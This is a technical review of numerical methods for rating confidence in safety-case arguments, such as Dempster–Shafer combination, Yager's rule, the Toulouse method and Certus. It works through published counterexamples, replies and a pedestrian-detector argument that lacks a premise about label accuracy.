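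### Three requirements outvote a fourth

Yager's rule makes more difference to a method that Zeng, Lu and Zhong proposed in 2013. They rate each claim by spreading mass over five grades of confidence, from very low to very high, plus "unknown". To merge several claims into a higher one, they first discount each by its weight divided by the largest weight. They then apply Dempster's rule, and the grade with the most mass becomes the rating of the higher claim. (The published equations contain errors, so Graydon and Holloway had to work out the rule partly from the results.)

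The example concerns four safety requirements for engine software, including anti-ice control and signal monitoring. In the altered version, three requirements have strong support, each with 0.83 of its mass on "very high". The fourth, signal monitoring, has almost no support, with 0.83 of its mass on "very low". Its weight is 0.188 and the largest weight is 0.312, so discounting multiplies its masses by about 0.6, which leaves 0.50 on "very low" and 0.41 on "unknown".

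The other three requirements have almost no mass on "very low", so when Dempster's rule multiplies the masses, nearly all the support for "very low" ends up in the conflict (K = 0.72), which normalisation then removes. The software as a whole receives 0.973 on "very high", compared with 0.988 when all four requirements have strong support.

The right-hand column below is again a new calculation. It applies Yager's rule at each goal, after the discounting:

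| Ratings of the four requirements | Result for the software, with the modified Dempster's rule | Result with Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The original example, mostly medium and high | medium 0.58, unknown 0.001 | medium 0.11, unknown 0.78 |
| All four very high | very high 0.99, unknown 0.001 | very high 0.55, unknown 0.41 |
| Three very high, one very low | very high 0.97, unknown 0.001 | very high 0.25, unknown 0.68 |

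Yager's rule removes the masking. When the support for one requirement disappears, the mass on "very high" falls by more than half, and "unknown" is the largest category. But "unknown" is even larger in the original example, where nothing is missing. The rule treats "medium" and "high" as contradictory, just like "very low" and "very high", so ordinary differences between neighbouring grades accumulate as conflict. An engineer who saw 0.68 on "unknown" couldn't tell whether part of the argument lacked support or the ratings just varied a little.

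The underlying mistake seems to be using Dempster's rule to merge evidence about the four requirements at all. Strong evidence about anti-ice control doesn't contradict weak evidence about signal monitoring, because they answer different questions. Dempster's rule treats all four sets of evidence as if they were about the same fact, so three outweigh the fourth. Cyra and Górski's product for necessary conditions would have prevented that.

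Zeng and colleagues also observed that combination raises high values, lowers low values and reduces uncertainty. They considered this a strength of the method because they thought it agreed with common sense. This behaviour is sensible when independent sources address the same claim.

A third masking example involves real conflict. Duan and colleagues assessed an airport X-ray scanner in 2015 with the consensus operator from Subjective Logic. Graydon and Holloway suppose that a proof supports the scanner's software at (0.95, 0, 0.05) and that a failed test opposes it at (0, 0.95, 0.05). The operator gives (0.49, 0.49, 0.03), which leaves almost no uncertainty even though the two items contradict each other. The next step treats the software and a timer interlock as if either safeguard were enough, and belief in the top claim comes out at 0.90.

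Yager's rule would give the software (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) and the top claim about (0.82, 0.01, 0.17). That is better, but most of the belief remains because the interlock alone supplies 0.81 of it. The top claim is that all causes of over-radiation have been eliminated, which seems to require both safeguards.

### Nineteen hazards or one

Engineers can describe a set of dangerous states as one hazard or split it into several without changing the system or the evidence. Graydon and Holloway argue that this choice shouldn't substantially change anyone's confidence.

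To test this, they return to the 21 hazards, without the operating history. Someone has entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so they rate its proof at (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). They then merge hazards 1 to 19 into a single hazard, still at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which leaves three hazards in the list. The sufficiency of the top goal is:

- With 21 hazards: (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765
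- With 3 hazards: (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

The review gives the merged argument a sufficiency of 0.079 and an uncertainty of 0.868, and concludes that the argument is unacceptable. It gets these numbers by dividing the total for three hazards by 21 instead of 3. The correct triple is (0.555, 0.370, 0.075), and the argument would still pass the test that compares uncertainty with sufficiency. The drop from 0.765 to 0.555 is therefore much smaller than the review claims, though it crosses a threshold of 0.7.

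| Rule at G3 | 21 hazards | 3 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | (0.765, 0.139, 0.096) | (0.555, 0.370, 0.075) |
| Yager's (new calculation) | (0.758, 0.138, 0.105) | (0.503, 0.363, 0.133) |

Yager's rule doesn't help here either, because it affects only G3, which the merger doesn't change. The equal weights cause the problem. If the merged hazard had a weight of 19, both lists would give 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues left the choice of weights to the reviewer, but in the reviewed papers, every example argument over hazards that states its weights uses equal ones.

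The example also assumes that the merged hazard should be assigned the same belief, 0.8, as each of its nineteen parts. This is reasonable if a single flaw, such as a fault in the theorem prover, would invalidate all nineteen proofs at once. If each proof could fail independently, the belief that all nineteen hold would be 0.8 to the power of 19, or about 0.014. In that case, even a careful method would need different inputs for the two lists.

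Multiplying has the opposite fault. Graydon and Holloway apply Cyra and Górski's method to an imagined argument that requires all of twenty hazards to be under control. A reviewer is sure about four, has very high confidence in thirteen and high confidence in three. The software from Górski's group rates the system "with very low confidence acceptable". It gives the same rating to a system in which nineteen hazards are certainly under control and the twentieth has almost no supporting evidence. Any threshold that rejects the second system also rejects the first, which seems much better. No evidence conflicts in this step, so Yager's rule would give the same result.

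The low rating may not be wrong. On the evenly spaced scale, "very high" confidence means 0.8. If thirteen hazards each have an independent 20% chance of being out of control, at least one almost certainly is. The problem may be that 0.8 is too low a number for "very high" confidence. At 0.99 each, the thirteen beliefs would multiply to 0.88.

### A perfect score for incompetent engineers

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns checklist answers into numbers. It splits confidence in an item of evidence into trustworthiness and appropriateness, then into narrower factors such as staff competence and independence. For each checklist question, an assessor picks one of five answers, from "definitely not" to "absolutely", and gives a percentage for how sure they are. An assessor who knows nothing about the question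 can leave all the mass unassigned.

Their example concerns a hazard log, the record of the dangers that engineers have identified. Two questions cover independence. The assessor answers "yes" to the first with 80% confidence and "absolutely" to the second with 100%. The questions have weights of 0.5, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Multiply each answer by its weight. The first question gives 0.4 to "yes", 0.1 to doubt and 0.5 to a reserve for the other question. The second gives 0.5 to "absolutely" and 0.5 to the reserve.
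2. Combine them as in Dempster's rule. "Yes" and "absolutely" conflict, so K = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the remaining products are divided by 0.8.
3. Remove what is left of the reserve and rescale the rest.

The result is 0.364 for "yes", 0.545 for "absolutely" and 0.091 for doubt. After two more questions about competence, the result for the log's trustworthiness is 0.099 for medium, 0.452 for high, 0.281 for very high and 0.168 for doubt.

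Nair and colleagues then take the median of the five masses, which is 0.099, and report medium confidence. This is a mistake, because most of the assigned mass lies at high or above, which makes the median grade high.

Graydon and Holloway instead criticize the questions, one of which is whether there is information on the staff's competence. Suppose two engineers have a long, well-documented history of incompetence, but they work independently and attended the required workshops. An assessor could truthfully answer "absolutely" to all four questions with full confidence, and the hazard log would get the highest possible score. Yager's rule would give the same score because the answers agree perfectly. Rewording the question would fix this example, but the formula can't detect when a checklist contains the wrong questions.

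### The evidence in favour

Graydon and Holloway found three kinds of support for the methods, and only two involved data. One was Cyra and Górski's experiment with students, which Graydon and Holloway call encouraging but limited. The other was a survey about the Evidential Reasoning method.

In the 2014 version of that survey, nine safety practitioners received a presentation and a video of the software, then filled in a questionnaire. Nair and colleagues had invited people they knew and advertised on a professional networking site. A later version had 21 respondents. Four of them strongly agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence, nine agreed and eight were neutral.

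Graydon and Holloway give two reasons to discount the favourable count of 13 out of 21 with nobody opposed. People often give the answer that researchers seem to want, and the papers describe no precautions against this. More seriously, nobody knows whether safety experts can judge a method's accuracy from a presentation. Accuracy may depend on how well assessors choose weights and ratings in practice, and the respondents had no data about that. To test accuracy, researchers would need to check the method's scores against arguments whose quality was already known from another source.

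The remaining support was theoretical. Nair and colleagues point out that Evidential Reasoning satisfies certain axioms. For example, if every factor receives the same grade with certainty, so does the whole, and if any factor is partly unassessed, so is the whole. Graydon and Holloway reply that other rules, including a plain average, satisfy the same axioms and give different numbers. The axioms rule out some bad methods, but satisfying them doesn't show that a method's numbers are accurate.

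### How much a counterexample proves

A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might give good results in most real arguments and fail only in extreme ones, but they say its proponents would need to show this through experiments or historical studies. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong.

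Some of the examples depend on a judgement about what is plausible. Hardly anyone would defend the result for the hazard that keeps occurring, but the result for the twenty imperfectly controlled hazards is open to argument. The reviewers also had to guess how a score would lead to a decision, since few of the papers explain this.

Masking is not necessarily a serious problem if engineers investigate every failed test whatever the final score, but they might use a good score as an excuse not to. Graydon and Holloway conclude that, without strong direct evidence of accuracy, there is "no plausible justification" for relying on these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy.

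NASA's reviewers suggest three ways to test the methods in future work. Different people applying a method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also score similarly. Finally, systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents, though this would be hard to check because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

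### Replies from proponents

In response to the review, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) proposed a new method in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* and tested it on several of the counterexamples. They attribute the earlier failures partly to the combination rules of Dempster–Shafer theory. That explanation fits the engine software example, but it was averaging that hid the recurring hazard.

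Their method uses a Bayesian network to calculate a lower limit on belief. It counts only the case where every premise is true and the inference is sound, so a false premise can't leave much belief in the conclusion. Applied to a similar argument, it gives:

| Case | Belief that the system is acceptably safe |
|---|---|
| 2 hazards | 0.81 |
| 20 hazards | 0.56 |
| 20 hazards, contrary evidence about one | 0.057 |
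| 20 hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.057 |
| 2 hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.08 |

One bad hazard is no longer masked and now makes the whole argument fail, as it should when the claim covers all the hazards. Nešić and colleagues also count the last two rows as a success, because the belief is low regardless of the number of hazards.

In the first two rows, adding eighteen hazards, each with good evidence, lowers the belief from 0.81 to 0.56. Nešić and colleagues defend this by arguing that more imperfectly controlled hazards mean more doubt, which is right if the hazards are new. But if an engineer has only split one hazard into nineteen, the belief drops below a threshold of 0.7 for no good reason. They tested splitting hazards only where evidence was missing and the belief was bound to be low.

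Their method also multiplies, so it could magnify small doubts as Cyra and Górski's does. It passes the test with thirteen hazards at "very high" confidence, giving 0.6, but they set "very high" at 0.99 instead of 0.8. They also rated one hazard "high" where Graydon and Holloway had three. The favourable result depends a good deal on these inputs.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, state that their new method is not susceptible to the counterexamples. They had previously multiplied the confidence in each sub-claim or added up the doubts. Both approaches gave very low confidence in the top claim of almost any argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use. If confidence is 0.8 for each of twenty hazards, for example, the doubts add up to 20 × 0.2 = 4, and the guaranteed confidence is zero. They now choose a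 formula according to how the sub-claims relate, such as whether they address the same concern in different ways or divide it between them.

They also defend the use of numbers in general. They note that people took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that this contributed to a major strategic failure. But they concede that numbers can mislead too, as when managers of the Challenger space shuttle trusted quantitative risk estimates over their engineers' worries about seals in cold weather.

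The most promising part of Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is that they calculate confidence only after checking the logic of the argument and dealing with every defeater. Engineers must refute each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. An operating history full of accidents would stop the assessment before anyone calculated confidence. If this works, little contrary evidence remains when the calculation begins, so K is near zero and Dempster's and Yager's rules would give almost the same result.

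## The Toulouse method for propagating confidence

The Toulouse method calculates belief in a safety claim from ratings of how far each premise deserves belief and how far the claim's truth or falsity depends on that premise. A group at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, has developed the method since 2015 for arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. Diemert treats its latest version as representative of the methods that use Dempster–Shafer theory. This version represents inferences as logical rules with their own masses and uses Dempster's rule to combine them with the masses on the premises.

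### Confidence without disbelief

In the first version of the method, *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) assume that the evidence at the bottom of a safety case cannot be false. Disbelief is therefore always 0, and one number g, the confidence, describes each claim. In the notation used so far, the triple is (g, 0, 1 − g).

The Toulouse method distinguishes two sources of doubt. An item of evidence may not be trustworthy, which lowers g for the evidence. It may also not be appropriate for the claim it supports, which lowers a separate number for the inference.

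Their example is a system that is "fit for use" because its tests are conclusive and because engineers have formally verified it. Each of these supports the claim without the other. Suppose confidence is 0.8 in the tests and 0.7 in the verification, and the inferences from them deserve 0.9 and 0.7. The tests then contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the verification contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the claim gets

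1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.49) = 0.857.

This is Hooper's formula for two witnesses, applied after discounting each witness. Guiochet and colleagues calculate it with a Bayesian network, which works because there is no disbelief and therefore no conflict. They also vary one input at a time to find the weak points of the argument. Confidence in the claim falls to 0.49 if confidence in the tests drops to 0, and reaches 0.949 if confidence in the tests rises to 1.

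When a claim needs all its premises together, the Toulouse method uses a different formula, in which each premise has a weight that measures how much confidence the claim loses without it. The average of the weights is also the confidence in the claim when every premise holds, so an engineer can't mark a premise as minor without also weakening the whole inference. For example, if one premise is essential (weight 1) and another hardly matters (weight 0.1), confidence in the claim is only 0.55 even when both premises are certain.

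This formula matters more than the first in practice. When the group applied the model to a rehabilitation robot, only two steps in the 65-node network offered alternative lines of support. All the other steps needed their premises together. The computation took a few minutes, but Guiochet and colleagues left open where the confidence values should come from.

### Rules with masses of their own

Wang's doctoral thesis replaced the single number with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*. The first paper in this line, *D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment*, distinguished three types of inference. By 2019, in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, Wang and colleagues had used Dempster's rule to help derive rules for one, two or any number of premises. Their preliminary validation was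 a sensitivity analysis, which can show whether the result moves in a sensible direction when an input changes, but not whether it is accurate.

From 2020, Yassir Idmessaoud continued the work with Guiochet and Didier Dubois, who co-invented the rule that assigns conflict to "B or C". *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) represents the link between premises and claim as logical expressions, assigns a mass to each, and derives the formula for the claim from those masses.

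For a single premise there are two expressions:

- The *direct rule*: if the premise holds, the claim holds.
- The *reverse rule*: if the premise fails, the claim fails.

The frame has four possible answers, because the premise and the claim can each be true or false. The direct rule excludes one of them, a true premise with a false claim. An engineer who trusts this rule to degree r puts mass r on the set of the three remaining answers and 1 − r on the whole frame. The reverse rule excludes a false premise with a true claim, and the engineer assigns it mass s in the same way.

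Let the premise have the triple (b, d, u). Dempster's rule multiplies its masses by those of the two rules, and the products fall into three groups:

| Premise | Rule | Product | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Direct rule applies | br | The claim holds |
| Fails | Reverse rule applies | ds | The claim fails |
| All other combinations | | 1 − br − ds | Either |

No product is contradictory, so K = 0 and there is nothing to normalise. The claim gets (br, ds, 1 − br − ds).

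For the stop-sign detector, the premise is that it meets the requirement on the test images, and the claim is that it meets the requirement on the road. If the premise has the triple (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with r = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the claim gets (0.72, 0.05, 0.23).

When r and s are equal, this is the ordinary discounting formula. When s = 0, a failed premise gives no evidence about the claim, which is Cyra and Górski's "sufficient" step. They also had reviewers rate the inference, but with one number, the belief in the warrant. Passing a test is often weak evidence of safety while failing it is strong evidence of danger, and an engineer can express this with two numbers.

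### Two premises

When a step has several premises, the engineer has to decide whether the rules apply to each premise alone or to all of them together. Diemert lists four types of step in the latest version: simple, conjunctive, disjunctive and hybrid. A conjunctive step needs all its premises, and has one direct rule for the premises jointly and a reverse rule for each. A disjunctive step has a direct rule for each premise and one reverse rule that applies only if they all fail.

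Writing r and s for the joint rules, and r₁, r₂, s₁ and s₂ for the individual ones, Dempster's rule gives:

| Type | Belief in the claim | Disbelief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | r b₁b₂ | 1 − (1 − s₁d₁)(1 − s₂d₂) |
| Disjunctive | 1 − (1 − r₁b₁)(1 − r₂b₂) | s d₁d₂ |

In the hybrid type, each premise supports the claim to some extent and the premises together support it to a greater extent. All six rules apply. The total product mass that supports the claim is

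B = 1 − (1 − r₁b₁)(1 − r₂b₂) + r b₁b₂(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

The first part is the disjunctive formula. The last term is the extra support from the joint rule, which counts only where neither individual rule has established the claim. The total against the claim, D, has the same form, with d in place of b and s in place of r. B reduces to the conjunctive formula if r₁ and r₂ are 0, and to the disjunctive formula if r is 0.

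To see the difference, suppose the stop-sign claim has two sub-goals beneath it in the GSN diagram:

- The detector meets the requirement on the test images, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).
- The detector meets the requirement in supervised road trials, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).

In this example, each individual rule has a mass of 0.5 and each joint rule has a mass of 0.9. A conjunctive step gives a belief of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 and a disbelief of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.098. A disjunctive step gives a belief of 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 and a disbelief of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. A hybrid step gives a belief of 0.61 + 0.126 = 0.736 and a disbelief of about 0.100. In the hybrid step, a small amount of mass counts toward both belief and disbelief, and this mass is the conflict.

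The second column of results below repeats the calculation for road trials that went badly, at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1):

| Type of step | Road trials went well | Road trials went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | (0.07, 0.43, 0.50) |
| Disjunctive | (0.61, 0.01, 0.38) | (0.43, 0.07, 0.50) |
| Hybrid, with Dempster's rule | (0.73, 0.06, 0.21) | (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) |
| Hybrid, with Yager's rule | (0.70, 0.06, 0.24) | (0.29, 0.29, 0.43) |

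When the trials go badly, belief in the claim is 0.07 or 0.43 depending on whether the engineer calls the step conjunctive or disjunctive. The choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules moves it by about 0.06 at most. (It can still decide an acceptance. In the good case the hybrid belief is 0.726 with one rule and just under 0.7 with the other.)

All these formulas assume that the premises are independent. If two premises rest on the same item of evidence, with a belief of 0.8, a conjunctive step with a certain rule returns 0.64, which is conservative. A disjunctive step with certain rules counts the evidence twice and returns 0.96.

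The conjunctive type also magnifies small doubts, as Cyra and Górski's product does. In the NASA reviewers' argument over 21 hazards, if every rule is certain and the bad operating history is left out, the top claim gets a belief of 0.009 and a disbelief of 0.89. Adding the operating history raises the disbelief to 0.96. The other hazards no longer mask the recurring one, but the argument had already failed before it was added. A reviewer who assigns a disbelief of 0.1 out of general caution probably doesn't mean that twenty such doubts should add up to near certainty that something is wrong.

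### Where the conflict comes from

Conjunctive and disjunctive steps avoid the mistake in the engine software example, where evidence about separate requirements counted as contradictory. In a conjunctive step, the direct rule applies only if every premise holds, and a reverse rule only if some premise fails. In a disjunctive step, a direct rule applies only if some premise holds, and the reverse rule only if every premise fails. Direct and reverse rules therefore can't both apply in either kind of step, so K is 0 whatever the ratings, and Yager's rule would give the same results as Dempster's.

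A hybrid step is different. If the image tests succeed and the road trials fail, one premise's direct rule establishes the claim while the other's reverse rule refutes it. The conflict is

K = r₁b₁s₂d₂ + s₁d₁r₂b₂.

In the example, K is 0.04 when the road trials go well and 0.16 when they go badly. Dempster's rule gives a belief of (B − K) / (1 − K) and a disbelief of (D − K) / (1 − K). Yager's rule gives a belief of B − K and a disbelief of D − K, and adds K to the uncertainty.

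If all the individual rules are certain, the hybrid formula becomes Dempster's rule applied directly to the two triples, as though each premise were a report on the claim itself. It then has the same drawbacks as Dempster's rule.

But in this scheme, the rules "if the image tests succeed, the detector is good enough" and "if the road trials fail, it is not" together imply that the image tests can't succeed when the road trials fail. If an engineer asserts both rules and then sees that combination, one of the rules or one of the results must be wrong. Dividing by 1 − K discards the combination and keeps the masses on the rules. It seems better to weaken the rule that failed, which for the detector is presumably the one about the image tests.

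Guiochet and colleagues avoided the issue by excluding disbelief. Later versions allow disbelief, and by 2022 the group was presenting its model as handling both conflicting and incomplete information. Almost every step in the robot argument needed all its premises, so conflict may seldom appear in real applications. But a hybrid step is the natural choice for the tests and trials of a learned component.

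### Turning ratings into masses

Hardly any safety experts think in triples, so they instead give a *decision* about a claim, from rejectable to acceptable, and a *confidence* in that decision, as in Cyra and Górski's method. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* (2017) applies this to the lowest claims in an argument and reports a survey of safety experts as a preliminary validation. In the latest version, the expert picks a cell on a five-by-five grid of decision and confidence levels.

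Some cells are forbidden. Diemert calls the restriction Jøsang's constraint, after the inventor of Subjective Logic: an extreme decision requires high confidence, so nobody may call a claim fully acceptable with no confidence at all. The constraint follows if the decision is the probability that Smets's conversion would produce, b + u/2, and the confidence is b + d. Solving for the masses gives

b = (Conf + 2Dec − 1) / 2, d = (Conf − 2Dec + 1) / 2, u = 1 − Conf.

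Neither b nor d can be negative, so the confidence must be at least the distance between 2Dec and 1. On the grid, the permitted ratings form a triangle with complete ignorance at its tip, where the decision is in the middle of the scale and the confidence is zero.

If both scales run evenly from 0 to 1, the second-highest level on each is 0.75, and the pair gives the masses (0.625, 0.125, 0.25). Cyra and Górski's formula gives (0.56, 0.19, 0.25) for the same two values, so the masses depend on the formula as well as the rating. Only 13 of the 25 combinations of levels are permitted.

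The rules also need masses, which an expert can supply by rating the claim under two assumptions. If the premise certainly holds, the formula for one premise gives the claim (r, 0, 1 − r), so rating the claim as if the premise were true supplies r. Rating it as if the premise were false supplies s. However, few cells on the grid fit these ratings. A triple with no disbelief lies on one edge of the triangle, where an evenly spaced grid has only three cells, for r values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Diemert describes users entering the rule masses as numbers, which avoids this problem but brings back the decimals that the grid was meant to replace.

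In a hybrid step, the expert's answers must also be consistent with one another. When both premises hold, belief in the claim is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r). An expert who says that each premise alone justifies a belief of 0.5 must therefore accept at least 0.75 for the two together. An expert who thinks the premises largely repeat each other might reasonably answer 0.6, which no value of r can produce.

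Wang and colleagues asked experts to rate small fragments of argument and fitted the parameters to their answers. For *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), they drew up a GSN argument from the European railway standards EN 5012x, which prescribe techniques without stating how each one contributes to safety. The paper attributes the choice of techniques to experts' belief in their effectiveness, and uses a survey of safety experts to quantify that belief. The survey is a reasonable way to make an industry's assumptions visible, but it can't show whether the techniques work, because the experts surveyed share those assumptions.

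The user sees the final result on the same grid. In the stop-sign example with good road trials, the conjunctive result of (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) and the disjunctive result of (0.61, 0.01, 0.38) are both nearest to the cell with the second-highest decision and the middle confidence. With bad road trials, the two versions of the hybrid step both give the middle decision, but they fall in different cells because the confidence is second-highest with Dempster's rule and middle with Yager's. The fairly confident verdict of "neither acceptable nor rejectable" from Dempster's rule is odd, given one success and one failure.

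### Words instead of numbers

The five levels are ordered, but nothing shows that they are evenly spaced or that the second-highest means 0.75, so converting an expert's chosen level into a number adds precision the expert didn't supply. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* (2022) gives this as the reason for a version without numbers, since the figures in such calculations are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs".

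The alternative uses *qualitative capacities*, which rate propositions on an ordered scale such as none, low, medium, high and full. These grades can't be multiplied or added, so the method uses the smaller of two grades in place of their product and the larger in place of their sum. If one premise is rated high, another medium and the joint rule high, a conjunctive claim is rated medium, the lowest of the three.

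This keeps confidence from collapsing in long arguments, because the lowest of twenty "high" grades is still "high". One poorly supported premise lowers the whole claim to its own grade, so stronger premises can't mask it. But doubts no longer accumulate, so a claim with twenty equally imperfect premises gets the same grade as a claim with only one. Agreement doesn't accumulate either, so two independent lines of support at "medium" leave a disjunctive claim at "medium".

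Each version discards something the other keeps, and the group has since used both. Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, collect both kinds of rating at once and apply them to an argument template for the robustness of machine-learned models. The setting is unusual because many of the techniques are immature and, at the start of a project, there is no evidence yet, only a template with several possible ways of arguing. The calculation is meant to help the product's owner choose among them. This use is more modest than approving a finished system, and errors in the numbers would matter less, because the engineers still have to produce the evidence for the chosen approach.

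### The effort of applying it

The NASA reviewers complained that none of the proposals came with evidence that it would stay practical for a large argument. A decade later, in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort required by the Toulouse method, a Bayesian network method by Hobbs and Lloyd, and their own method, Certus.

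Certus is a small programming language for expressing belief. Users choose from nine levels of belief, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain", and write an expression for each step that computes the claim's level from the levels of its premises. Ready-made expressions take the lowest level or something close to the average. Certus also represents defeaters, which the other two methods do not.

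Diemert and Weber count the decisions a user has to make. They model an argument as a regular tree sized from six published cases, with 226 claims and 132 items of evidence, or about 350 nodes. In the worst case, the user sets every parameter by hand. In the average case, software fills in sensible defaults for four out of five steps.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
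|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Certus does so badly in the worst case because a user could write a separate line for every combination of levels, or 81 lines for a step with two premises.

Diemert and Weber estimated the hours rather than measuring them. They assume five minutes for each decision about evidence and half a minute for each decision about a step, figures they say they chose by intuition. They also disclose that Diemert works for Critical Systems Labs, a Vancouver company that sells tools for managing assurance cases. Their own method does best on the average measure, but they publish the formula and every parameter, so anyone can check how they got that result.

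The gap between 26 hours and 14 depends almost entirely on the assumption that users of the Toulouse method need five minutes to give a decision on each item of evidence and another five to give their confidence in it. But they give both by picking one cell on a grid, and presumably spend most of the five minutes reading the evidence, which they don't need to do twice. If the two count as a single judgement, the Toulouse method takes about 15 hours instead of 26, nearly the same as the other two methods.

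The worst case is also somewhat unfair to the Toulouse method. The model charges every step for the full set of hybrid rules. Conjunctive and disjunctive steps need only about half of them, and if every step were of those types, the total would fall from 1,716 decisions to about 1,100. (The worst-case hours for Certus seem to contain a slip. The paper gives 270, but 10,141 decisions at the stated speeds take about 94.)

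Even 26 hours is only three or four working days, probably little compared with the time it takes to write an argument of 350 nodes. But in a survey of practitioners published by Diemert, Weber and a colleague in 2025, the additional effort was a key barrier to adopting any method of assessing confidence. People may be unwilling to spend even a few days on a number they don't trust or can't explain. The requirements that Diemert drew from interviews with practitioners are consistent with this. They include keeping the effort as low as reasonably practicable, reducing subjectivity, producing results that people can interpret, using mechanics they can understand, supporting defeaters, and giving guidance on when a method applies and when to stop.

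## A pedestrian detector and the missing premise

The methods described so far calculate confidence in an argument that somebody has already written. If the premises don't establish the claim, the claim can be false even when every premise is true. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, give an example from a self-driving car that detects pedestrians with a camera. They translated a short safety argument into logic and found a gap that neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's would have revealed. The argument's goal did not follow from its premises, because nobody had stated that the labels in the training data were correct.

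### Overlap and safety

The detector draws a rectangle, or *bounding box*, around each pedestrian it finds in an image. Engineers train and test it on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes, known as labels. A common score for a predicted box is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area it shares with the label divided by the total area the two cover. The score is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they coincide.

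Suppose a label is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and compare two predictions:

| Predicted box | IoU | Covers the whole label? |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only the left 30 pixels, at full height | 0.60 | No |
| 100 by 120 pixels, with the label inside it | 0.42 | Yes |

The box with the higher score is more dangerous because it leaves out part of the pedestrian, and a car that treats everything outside the box as free space could hit that part. The second box contains the whole pedestrian, so a car that never enters it can't hit them. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the label.

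Standard scores are still some guide to safety, however. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how strongly several scores for three-dimensional detectors correlate with the collision rate in simulated driving. The figure is 0.70 for mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, and 0.81 for a broader standard score. It is also 0.81 for a measure of whether the detector's boxes cover the near side of an object, and rises to 0.93 when that measure is combined with the broader score. Coverage therefore seems to add to the standard scores rather than replace them.

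### Enlarging every box

Instead of retraining the detector, Cheng and colleagues add a step after it, called a *post-processor*, that enlarges each box:

1. For each predicted box in the training images that does not cover its label, measure how much wider and taller it would have to be.
2. Take the largest width ratio and the largest height ratio.
3. In operation, enlarge every predicted box by these two ratios.

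In their illustration, three boxes need width ratios of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and height ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The post-processor therefore makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, which multiplies its area by 2.28. A prediction that already fits a label of 50 by 100 pixels grows to 95 by 120, so the car has to leave more room than necessary. The post-processor also can't help if the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

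### The argument and its proof

The first version of the argument has a goal, G1, and two supporting claims, E1 and E2. It refers to the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the car is meant to drive.

- **G1:** In the operational design domain, the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians.
- **E1:** The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain.
- **E2:** In the training data, the enlarged boxes cover the labels.

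G1 does not follow from E1 and E2, because G1 is about pedestrians and E2 is only about their labels. If the annotators always left out people's feet, the enlarged boxes could cover every label but not the feet, which would make G1 false even though E1 and E2 were true.

Cheng and colleagues found that the proof needs two more premises:

- **E3:** In the training data, each label covers the actual pedestrian.
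- **E4:** If box A covers box B, and B covers C, then A covers C.

They checked the completed proof with PVS, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated premises. In the training images, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3), so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian (E4). E1 then extends this result to the operational design domain, which gives G1.

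E3 is a factual claim that the labels could contradict. E4 is purely geometric, and the proof needs it as a separate premise only because Cheng and colleagues did not define "cover" in PVS. If they had defined it by comparing the edges of the boxes, PVS could have derived E4.

The stop-sign argument may have the same gap. Its test results compare the detector's output with labels, but its goal is about signs on the road. It needs its own version of E3 unless the claim that the test images are "sufficient" includes the accuracy of their labels.

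### Full confidence in an incomplete argument

If an engineer has full confidence in E1 and E2, combining them gives full confidence in G1, although G1 does not follow. Cheng and colleagues raise this objection against methods that use Dempster's rule, but do not work through a calculation. The table shows the belief in G1 under four ways of combining the two premises, first with (1, 0, 0) for each and then with (0.9, 0, 0.1):

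| Method | Each premise at 1 | Each premise at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1 | 0.99 |
| Yager's rule | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average | 1 | 0.90 |
| Product | 1 | 0.81 |

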